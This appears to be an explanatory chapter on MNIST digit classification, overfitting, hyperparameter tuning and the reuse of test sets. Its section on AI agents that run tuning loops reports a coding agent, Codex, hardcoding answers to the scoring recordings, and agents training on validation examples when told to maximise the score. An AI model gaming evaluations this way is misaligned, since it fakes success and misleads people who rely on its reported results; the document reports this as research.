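The nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training, but it has to compare each new image with every stored one. The network with a hidden layer computes 300 weighted sums of the pixels, squashes them, and computes the ten outputs from the results. A support vector machine finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap on either side. The boundary can be curved because the machine uses products of pixels as well as single pixels. There are too many products to list, but the same result comes from multiplying the new image pixel by pixel with each of the stored training images closest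 to the boundary, called support vectors, adding up the results for each image, and raising each total to a power.

How the images are prepared can matter as much as the method. When LeCun and colleagues straightened slanted digits first, the linear classifier's error rate dropped from 12 to 8.4 percent and the 300-unit network's from 4.7 to 1.6 percent. Straightening reduced the variation in the images the network had to classify.

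*Novel Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Development Based on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (2025) reports an error rate of 3.69 percent for a plain nearest-neighbour search, which took more than 80 minutes for the 10,000 test images. Grouping the stored images so that each search covered only part of them cut the time to six seconds but raised the error rate to 5.64 percent.

The best results come from ensembles, groups of networks that vote on the label. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists four earlier ensembles with error rates from 0.21 down to 0.13 percent. An and colleagues reached 0.09 percent, or nine mistakes in 10,000, with nine convolutional networks voting in groups of three. Hajnal still names this as the best published result. It somewhat overstates the ensemble's accuracy, because An and colleagues chose the combination of networks by its score on the test set. Combinations they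 put together at random averaged 0.19 percent.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training set very well but does much worse on new examples, because it has learned chance features of the training set along with the pattern. For example, a classifier might give weight to a stray dot that appears in several training 3s.

The standard theory in 1998 tied overfitting to capacity, a measure of how flexibly a model can fit whatever labels it gets. LeCun and colleagues summarise it in a formula for the gap between the two error rates:

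$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = k\left(\frac{h}{P}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is the capacity, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 1. More examples shrink the gap, and more capacity widens it. More capacity also lowers the training error, so there should be a best size somewhere in the middle. A common remedy for a model that is too flexible is regularisation, which usually means adding a penalty for large weights to the loss.

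The 300-unit network had about four times as many parameters as there were training images, which should have made it far too flexible. A network with 1,000 units had 795,010 parameters, yet its error rate was slightly lower, at 4.5 percent. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that gradient descent limits a network's capacity by itself, because the weights start out small and a network with small weights behaves much like a linear classifier.

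Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 100 pixels each, with no penalty for large weights. A hidden layer of 32 units was enough to get every training image right. The test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not go back up even when the network had more parameters than training examples. By the standard theory, the extra units should have made the test error worse, since 32 units already fit the training set perfectly.

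An experiment by Zhang and colleagues in 2017 counts against the idea that large networks are less flexible in practice than they look on paper. They gave random labels to the images in a standard collection, and popular networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. The test error was as bad as one would expect, since the labels had nothing to do with the images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that these networks can fit almost anything, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why they do well on real labels.

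### Why large networks can still generalise

A leading current explanation is that networks favour simple rules. Many rules fit the whole training set but disagree about new images, and training tends to reach the simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on a task small enough to analyse fully. The network had to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones. They trained it on 64 of the strings and tested it on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ ways to label the test strings without making any mistake on the training strings, and picking one at random would get half the test strings right on average. The networks did far better than that when the true rule was simple, meaning that a compression program can greatly shorten the list of its 128 answers.

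Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' preference for simple rules by starting training from much larger random weights. The altered networks still fitted all the training strings, but they made many more mistakes on the test strings when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly. Larger starting weights also raised the error rate of networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. This is good evidence that the preference matters, because the training data and the fit to them stayed the same and only the preference changed.

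In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that extra parameters don't hurt because, as a network grows, the parameter settings that amount to simple rules take up a larger share of all the settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to end up at one of them. Other researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training set, and the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that most of the tendency toward simple rules comes from the network's design rather than the training method. Wilson says the exact reason this tendency is stronger in larger networks is an open question.

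Wilson also holds that established theory already covers the case, and gives a bound that depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. If the network fits into $C$ bits under a coding scheme fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate is, leaving out a small term, no more than

$$\hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a classifier that could be compressed to 1,000 bytes and made no training mistakes would have a true error rate of at most about 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence. LeNet-5 stored at one byte per parameter takes up 480,000 bits, so the same bound is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative. Researchers have obtained much better bounds by compressing networks heavily. Wilson cites one of 16.6 percent for a network with millions of parameters on a set of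 small colour photographs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for simple rules explains good test results only together with some reason why simple rules suit the data. The classical theorems show that a small or inflexible class of models generalises reliably, whatever the data are like, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single simple rule chosen from an enormous class. Compression bounds are useful only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, which depends on the data. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the rules. Mingard and colleagues partly agree. They make structured data an essential part of their explanation and say that the field has not reached a consensus.

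Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how people produce datasets. MNIST fits that suggestion well. Before training, people used software to cut the digits apart, scale them to one size and centre them, and each step removed variation that a classifier would otherwise have had to handle.

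## Tuning the settings on a validation set

Gradient descent finds a network's weights, but the builders have to choose the learning rate, the number of layers and the other hyperparameters. The training loss is a poor guide to these, because a larger network that trains for longer nearly always has a lower loss. So builders compare settings by their error rates on the validation set.

They work in a loop. They pick some settings, fit a network, score it on the validation images, look at the ones it got wrong, change something and fit again. For a digit network they typically change:

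- the learning rate, and how quickly it falls during training
- the batch size and the number of passes through the training set
- the number of layers, and of filters or units in each
- the penalty for large weights
- the preprocessing, and how far to shift, rotate or stretch the distorted copies

The network's mistakes on the validation set help developers decide what to change next. If it also gets many training images wrong, it may be too small, or the learning rate may be too high. If it recognizes upright 7s but mistakes strongly slanted ones for 1s, adding slanted copies to the training set could help. If people can't read the images it still gets wrong, more tuning is probably pointless.

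Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends spending most of the effort on understanding the problem and only a little on getting the best score. Builders should first find out which hyperparameters strongly affect the validation error and which need retuning together. Otherwise they may keep an ineffective change just because it was present in a good run.

### Taking a validation set out of MNIST

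MNIST has no validation set, so builders commonly hold out 10,000 of the 60,000 training images and fit on the other 50,000. Drawing the 10,000 at random is easiest, but it puts digits by most writers in both sets. This tends to make the validation error too low and could favour settings that work by matching a digit to others in the same handwriting.

Splitting by writer avoids this. The standard MNIST files don't name the writers, but builders can look them up because Yadav and Bottou matched the images to the original NIST files. Holding out 90 of the roughly 540 people who wrote the training digits gives a validation set of about 10,000 images. After choosing the settings, many builders fit the network again on all 60,000 images to make use of the held-out ones.

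Some people skip the validation set and tune on the test set. Slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) present this as the typical workflow in machine learning, in contrast to the ideal one with three sets. In the typical workflow, researchers download a dataset with a fixed split and look only at the test score.

The University of Cambridge notes give an example of how tuning on the test set can mislead. A researcher's new method gets 64 of 100 test items right, while an older method gets 68. The researcher keeps changing a setting and after eight experiments reaches 77. But both methods may classify 40 percent of items reliably and guess on the rest with even odds, which gives each a true accuracy of 70 percent. Changing the setting would then only change which guesses happen to be right. In that case, at least one of eight independent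 versions would score 77 or more almost a third of the time. The nine-mistake MNIST ensemble of An and colleagues was chosen by its test score and benefited from the same kind of luck.

### Grid search, random search and early stopping

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Five learning rates, four batch sizes, four numbers of filters and three penalties make $5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 240$ training runs. LeNet-5 took two days or more to train in 1998, so 240 runs would have taken one processor well over a year. They would also test only five learning rates. If the learning rate matters a lot and the batch size hardly at all, many runs nearly repeat one another. Grid search is reasonable for one or two hyperparameters, or when the builders want a full table of how two of them interact.

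Random search draws every value at random from a range, so 60 runs test 60 different learning rates. The builders choose the number of runs based on the computing time they have. With 60 draws, the chance that at least one lands among the best 5 percent of possible settings is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95 percent, however many hyperparameters there are. The builders still have to recognise it by its validation score. Random search is usually the better choice with three or more hyperparameters, especially when nobody knows which of them matter.

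Early stopping is a way to choose the number of passes using a single training run. The program scores the network on the validation set after every pass and saves the parameters whenever the error reaches a new low. After, say, five passes without a new low, it stops and returns the saved parameters. Testing 5, 10, 15 and 20 passes separately would take four runs and a total of 50 passes, while early stopping takes one run of at most 20. LeNet-5's error on new digits settled after about ten of its 20 passes, so early stopping might have saved a day of computing.

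Early stopping is worth using for most networks, since the only extra work is scoring the network on the validation set. The main danger is stopping too soon, because the validation error goes up and down from pass to pass and sometimes drops again when the learning rate is lowered.

### Cross-validation

With few labelled images, a single validation set is either too small to give a precise score or so large that it leaves too little to train on. In $k$-fold cross-validation, builders divide the images into $k$ equal parts, or folds. They train $k$ networks with the same settings, validating each on a different fold and training it on the rest, and then average the $k$ error rates.

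With 500 labelled digits and five folds, each network trains on 400 images and is validated on the other 100, so all 500 contribute to the validation score. A classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent would make about 25 mistakes in total, which is a much better basis for comparing settings than the about five it would make on a single set of 100. Digits by the same writer should stay in the same fold.

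$k$-fold cross-validation needs $k$ training runs for every setting, so a random search of 60 settings takes 300 runs with five folds. On all of MNIST, five-fold cross-validation would reduce the standard error of a 1 percent error rate from about 0.1 percentage points, on 10,000 held-out images, to about 0.04. That is rarely worth five times the computing if each network takes days to train, but it can be for a fast method or a small dataset. The 0.04 is approximate because the networks' training sets overlap. Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, notes that no estimate of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution.

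### Why the winner's score is too good

Suppose the builders try 100 settings, and every one of the resulting classifiers has a true error rate of 1 percent. On 10,000 validation images, each classifier makes 100 mistakes on average, but the number varies with the luck of the draw. The standard error of the error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the middle. The winner will therefore show an error rate of about 0.75 percent, although it will make mistakes on 1 percent of new images, exactly like the other 99.

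Each of the 100 scores is an unbiased estimate, and the bias comes from picking the lowest. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \hat{R}(f_i)\Big] \le \min_i R(f_i).$$

The lowest score can't be higher than the score of the classifier with the lowest true error rate, and that classifier's score equals its true error rate on average. So the lowest score is, on average, at or below the lowest true error rate.

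In practice the bias is smaller, because all the classifiers face the same validation images. An 8 with a half-open loop is hard for nearly all of them, and a clean 1 is easy for nearly all of them. If the validation set happens to contain many half-open 8s, all the scores get worse together, which doesn't affect who wins. Only images that some classifiers get right and others get wrong can do that. If any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and a standard error of $\sigma$, the winner's average score is roughly

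$$R - c\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c$ is 1.5 for 10 settings, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Two classifiers with 1 percent error that share half their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.5, and if they share 80 percent it is about 0.8. With a true error rate of 1 percent and 10,000 images, the winner's average score would be:

| Settings tried | Independent scores | Half of mistakes shared | 80% of mistakes shared |
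|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85% | 0.89% | 0.93% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 0.82% | 0.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.68% | 0.77% | 0.86% |

The size of the validation set matters more than the number of settings tried. On 1,000 images, a classifier with a 1 percent error rate makes ten mistakes on average, but the best of 100 independent classifiers with that same error rate would make only about three, by chance.

This is why the winner needs a fresh test set. Its luck on the validation images does not carry over to images that played no part in choosing it, so its test score is right on average. If the builders don't like that score and go back to tuning, the test set becomes a second validation set, and they need a new test set for the final result.

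A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen classifier's error rate, but a better classifier may already have been passed over. Suppose one of the 100 classifiers has a true error rate of 0.8 percent and the others 1 percent. If their validation scores were independent, the better classifier would be chosen only about three times in ten, because one of the other 99 would usually score higher by chance. If the classifiers shared 80 percent of their mistakes, the better one would nearly always be chosen.

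Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish the same two problems in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They call it overtuning when a search ends with a setting that is truly worse than one that led earlier. They reanalysed published records of hyperparameter searches, excluding those that barely improved on their first setting. About 60 percent of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, but in about 10 percent the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made overtuning rarer and milder. The records they analysed most closely come from datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples, so the risk is probably lower for someone with 10,000 validation digits.

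Even identical settings can give different results. Fleuret trained a network on MNIST 100 times, changing only the random starting weights. The median error rate was 1.0 percent, the best 0.82 and the worst 1.3. The best rate matches the table's figure for 100 equally good classifiers that share half their mistakes, so it may be only luck with the test images. The worst rate is too far from the median for such luck to explain easily, so some of the networks were probably worse than others.

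The gap between the median and the best run is also about as large as the improvement that LeCun and colleagues got by adding 540,000 distorted images. Distortions help digit networks, but one run with them and one without would be weak evidence that they help. To find out whether a change helped, a builder should train several networks with each setting and compare the averages.

### What the designers supply

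People put a good deal of their own knowledge into a classifier when they choose its settings. Shared filters and slanted copies of the training images both add such knowledge, so some of what the network seems to have learned came from its designers. If the finished network still recognizes a 3 that has moved two pixels to the right, the reason may be largely its design and hardly at all the training images.

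Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would show how much of a network's accuracy depends on its designers' knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together. The scrambling makes no difference to a fully connected network, but a convolutional one should lose much of its advantage, because its filters would no longer cover connected pieces of a stroke.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats preprocessing choices as hyperparameters too and warns that people can overtune them in the same way. These choices are easy to overlook when counting the comparisons made on the validation set. A builder who straightens the digits, sees the validation error fall and keeps the change has made another comparison, even if the write-up mentions only the 60 settings tried in the random search.

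This weakens the claim that the network learned what a 3 looks like from labelled examples alone, though it doesn't make the classifier less accurate.

### AI agents that run the loop

AI agents, language models that write and run code over many steps, now do this kind of tuning. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a short program called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, an agent edits the training code of a small text model, trains the model for about five minutes and checks the validation loss. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the old code. In one night the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

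Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports a longer run of 700 experiments in two days, which found 20 improvements. Together they made a larger model train 11 percent faster. Some critics replied that automated searches over settings and network designs had existed for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

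One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The gains on the larger model are some evidence that they hadn't, because changes that improved the small model's score only by chance would be unlikely to speed up the larger model too.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI agents with human experts on eight machine-learning research tasks. The agent or expert proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported only the validation scores. The test score of the chosen submission decided the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

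The experts were better than the agents at telling real improvements from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The agents also relied heavily on existing knowledge. Of 540 agent submissions, many combined or modified known structural components, but none contained one new to the literature.

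*AIRA_2*, a 2026 paper, reports a possible drawback of choosing by validation score. In earlier experiments on a set of data-science competitions, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. That gap probably overstates the harm, because the best of many test scores is partly luck, and some of the extra medals would disappear on a third set of data.

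Agents can also overfit more directly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. The researchers used the same 258 recordings to guide the agents and to score them. OpenAI's Codex got an error score about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely by writing the answers to particular recordings into its program. It hardcoded 19 to 41 verse numbers in each of three runs, while Claude Code hardcoded none.

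In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers when the program failed, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation disappeared, but because they made all these changes at once, the study can't show which one was responsible. Codex's program did slightly better than Claude Code's on the held-out recordings, so Codex's earlier lead was not entirely due to memorisation.

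In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) measured overfitting on eight datasets, including two collections of photographs. Their agents could submit a model and see its validation score, but never the validation examples. Scores on the validation set and on a hidden holdout set stayed close, even after up to several hundred attempts on a task. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. A yes or no reveals very little about individual validation examples, so an agent has little to overfit to.

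Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10 percent better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The test was deliberately extreme, but it suggests that access to the examples is much more dangerous than making many attempts. The scores matched closely in the ordinary runs, but those validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, so the match may not hold for small sets.

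## Reading the test score

Suppose a finished classifier mislabels 100 of the 10,000 test images. Its error rate on those images is exactly 1 percent, but what people want to know is $R(f)$, the probability that it mislabels a fresh image from the same source. The 10,000 images may have been a slightly easy or slightly hard draw. To allow for this, Yadav and Bottou use the standard interval

$$\hat{R} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{n}},$$

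where $z$ is about 2 for 95 percent confidence. With 100 mistakes it gives 1 percent plus or minus 0.2. The 95 percent describes the method: if many teams each drew their own test set and worked out an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the width takes four times as many images.

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that works badly when there are few mistakes. For nine mistakes in 10,000 it gives 0.09 percent plus or minus 0.06, while an exact calculation gives a lopsided range from 0.04 to 0.17 percent.

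The margin of plus or minus 0.2 also assumes that the images are independent. The harder half of the MNIST test set comes from 250 students, who wrote about 20 digits each, and a student whose 7s look like 1s will cause several mistakes at once. Even a correlation of 0.05 between mistakes on digits by the same student would make the interval for that half about 1.4 times as wide. So the margin is probably a little too narrow.

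### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee instead of an approximation. It holds for any classifier, any data distribution and any number of images, provided that the images are i.i.d. and had no influence on the classifier:

$$P\big(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n = 10{,}000$ gives a margin $\varepsilon$ of 1.4 percentage points. That is seven times the margin from the first formula, because the bound also has to cover a classifier that is wrong half the time, which has the noisiest score. For a digit classifier with 100 mistakes, the bound guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 2.4 percent.

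The bound extends to many classifiers. The chance that at least one of $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The margin becomes 2.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and only 3.0 for a million, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of $k$.

All of this requires people to finalize the classifiers before seeing any test scores, which they seldom do. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a score on held-out data, the model then depends on that data.

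Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much damage this can do by simulating an attack on a two-class competition. The attacker submits many sets of random labels and keeps those that score above 50%. The final submission gives each example the label chosen by most of the kept sets. Each kept set matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels used for scoring, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The final submission did much better than guessing on those 4,000 but no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

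The false improvement grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. If the classifiers were fixed in advance, increasing their number from 1,000 to 100,000 would raise the margin only from 2.3 to 2.8 points.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

Often the question is which of two classifiers is better. Yadav and Bottou work through a case in which classifier A makes 200 mistakes and classifier B makes 170:

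| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,790 | 10 |
| A wrong | 40 | 160 |

The separate intervals, 2 percent and 1.7 percent with a margin of almost 0.3 each, overlap a good deal. But both classifiers were tested on the same images, so we can set aside the 160 mistakes they shared and compare them on the 50 images that exactly one of them got wrong. If A and B were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The actual difference is 30, more than four standard deviations. Chance alone would give B a lead this large only about once in 90,900 tries.

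The test set can be used for many comparisons. To keep the total risk of a false finding at 5 percent, a researcher can divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the finding that B is better than A still holds as one of 4,545 comparisons. The correction affects the error rate estimates much more. After 50 experiments, A's interval is 2 percent plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, which includes B's 1.7 percent. The correction assumes that the experiments were planned before any measurement, so it is only a rough guide when researchers learn from each score.

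Yadav and Bottou add that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. That is true only if the other classifier gets no image wrong that the first gets right. Even then the evidence is borderline, because if the two were equally good, all four mistakes would fall on the first classifier one time in 16, as often as four coin tosses all come up heads.

LeNet-5 made 95 mistakes after ordinary training and 82 when the training also included distorted copies. By the paired formula, the second network is reliably better only if the two shared at least 58 of their mistakes. Even then, a paired test on one network from each training method can't show which method is better, because Fleuret's networks differed by more than these two did despite having identical settings.

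### The lost digits

Hundreds of publications have reported error rates on the same 10,000 MNIST test images, and many researchers have tuned on them directly. If this had led to overfitting on those images, the published error rates would be too low, and some of the apparent progress would not be real.

Yadav and Bottou could check test scores with the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers never released, because nobody could have tuned on those. To rebuild them from the NIST files, they had to recover processing steps that the published description left vague, such as how to round the position of a digit's centre. They started with a few recognisable training images, such as the lightest zero, and adjusted their software until its training images closely matched MNIST's. Apart from a few images shifted by a whole pixel, no pixel in the training images differed by more than 3 on the scale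 from 0 to 255.

They then trained a range of classifiers on the standard training set and tested them on both groups of digits:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, three votes | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| One hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (a variant) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
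| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks from the 2010s with many more layers than LeNet-5. Every classifier did worse on the recovered digits. LeNet-5's error rate on rebuilt copies of the official 10,000 images was 0.81 percent, almost the same as on the originals, so flaws in the reconstruction do not explain the worse results.

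Reuse may explain only part of the increase. ResNet-18's rise is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, while LeNet-5's is about 2.6. It means little that all seven classifiers got worse, because an official test set that happened to be easy would have lowered all their error rates. The nearest-neighbour result suggests that the test set was easy. That classifier has almost nothing to tune except the number of votes, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's. The clean Census half of the official test set comes from only 48 people, while the Census digits among the recovered 50,000 come from many more.

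The ranking hardly changed. The ensemble was best on both sets, and the only classifiers in the table to change places were VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which had similar scores. The official test set was also a sound basis for choosing settings. The best network had 700 hidden units on the official set and 1,100 on the recovered digits, but networks with 300 to 1,100 units did about equally well on both.

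Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" is real but much milder than people feared, and that a change in the source of the data is far more harmful. Grother's experiment with the original NIST digits supports them. Switching from digits written by Census workers to digits written by students quadrupled the error rate. Reusing the test set for 25 years, together with any luck in the original draw, raised LeNet-5's error rate by a third.

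### New photographs for old benchmarks

The same pattern appears outside digit recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two photograph collections that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The team took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

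Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The models still kept nearly the same ranking.

If tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. They lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell by 2.9 points and the weakest by 12.5. A straight line fits the results well:

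$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7 \text{ points}.$$

So each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder, and they offer a simple model of how that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct label depends on the gap between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

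$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Making every image harder by the same amount moves all classifiers equally far along this curve. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. The best model's drop from 98.4 to 95.5 percent and the weakest one's drop from 85.6 to 73.1 both amount to a move of about 0.45 standard deviations. In percentage points the best model loses less because the curve is flatter near the top, which means its smaller drop is no proof that it copes better with unfamiliar images. Recht and colleagues themselves warn against treating the model as the true explanation.

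Recht and colleagues also have direct evidence that small differences in choosing images matter. Several paid workers had judged whether each candidate image for ImageNet showed a given class. From these candidates, Recht and colleagues built three test sets, all with correct labels. Accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than on the original test set when they used the images workers had selected most often, and 12 points lower when they used images selected about as often as the original ones. Difficulty can therefore change scores a lot, but it is unclear why accuracy fell on the images selected about as often as the originals, since the workers' selections suggest they should have been no harder.

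The experiment also doesn't rule out a fixed penalty from reuse, meaning a drop in score on new images that is about the same for every model. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would probably require truly i.i.d. images that nobody had used. The lost MNIST digits come close to meeting that requirement, and the total gap on them was at most 0.41 points.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

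Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle are well suited to measuring the effect of reusing a test set. Participants submit labels for the whole set, but until the competition ends they see only their score on one part of it, the public part. The final ranking depends on the rest, the private part. Most competitions divide the test set at random, so a submission that does much better on the public part than on the private part has probably adapted to the public part.

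Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of serious overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Results were more mixed among the top tenth of submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, for example, their public accuracy was about one point too high. Statistical tests also found more large gaps between the two scores than a random division should produce, especially among the best submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

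The few competitions with large gaps had other problems. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, a more extreme case of having many digits by the same writer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples, the size of MNIST's official test set, as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will use repeatedly.

### Why reuse has done so little harm

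One reason is that researchers' models resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. With the same accuracies but independent mistakes, the figure would have been 62 percent. When classifiers share mistakes, one is less likely to come out ahead by luck, and the same is true on a validation set.

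This similarity greatly increases the number of models that one test set can score accurately. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the scores of about 257,000 models fixed in advance are all within one point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about how the models share their mistakes raises it to around 100 million.

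Researchers can also protect the test set by limiting what its scores reveal. Blum and Hardt designed a competition scoreboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again. The error rate can fall by that margin only so many times before it reaches zero, so participants learn little about the hidden labels however many times they submit. Under the majority-vote attack, the Ladder's score stayed close to the truth. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as the usual scoreboard.

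Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are in effect following the Ladder's rule when they ask only whether a new model clearly beats the old record. That may well be part of the explanation, but the proven guarantee is too weak to account for what happened with MNIST. The error it allows scales as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which is about 12 percentage points for $n = 10{,}000$ images and $k = 1{,}000$ submissions, before multiplying by the omitted constant factor.

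*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes another way to limit what people learn from held-out data, called a reusable holdout. A program keeps the data hidden and compares each model's score on it with the model's score on the training set. If the two scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of models it can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as not too many of them overfit. The method would probably be too coarse for digits, because the best classifiers differ by hundredths of a percentage point.

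Similar models, cautious habits and paired comparison can all contribute at once, and Recht and colleagues found little in their results to favour one explanation over another. Most of this research comes from one circle of collaborators. Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote the photograph, Kaggle and similarity studies, and Moritz Hardt co-wrote the Kaggle and similarity studies and the Ladder paper. Yadav and Bottou independently reached much the same conclusion, with better control over where the test images came from.

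### Rankings and scores

In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their scores. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other image collections too. To test this further, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

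The MNIST results support this, although networks ranked close together, such as VGG-11 and ResNet-18, can change places. A researcher choosing between two network designs needs a ranking, but a ranking is much less useful to a bank deciding how many clerks to employ to check misread cheques. The bank needs the error rate on its own cheques, and a published MNIST score is a poor substitute for that.

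### The last few mistakes

As error rates fall, a larger share of the remaining mistakes are on digits that people also struggle with, like the ambiguous ones among LeNet-5's 82 mistakes. The person who labelled students' digits for the Census conference had an error rate of 1.57 percent. At that rate, a person would misread about 79 of the 5,001 student digits in the MNIST test set, close to LeNet-5's total for the whole set. But the labeller was working fast, and a careful reader would surely do better, so the comparison is weak evidence that a network reads digits better than people do.

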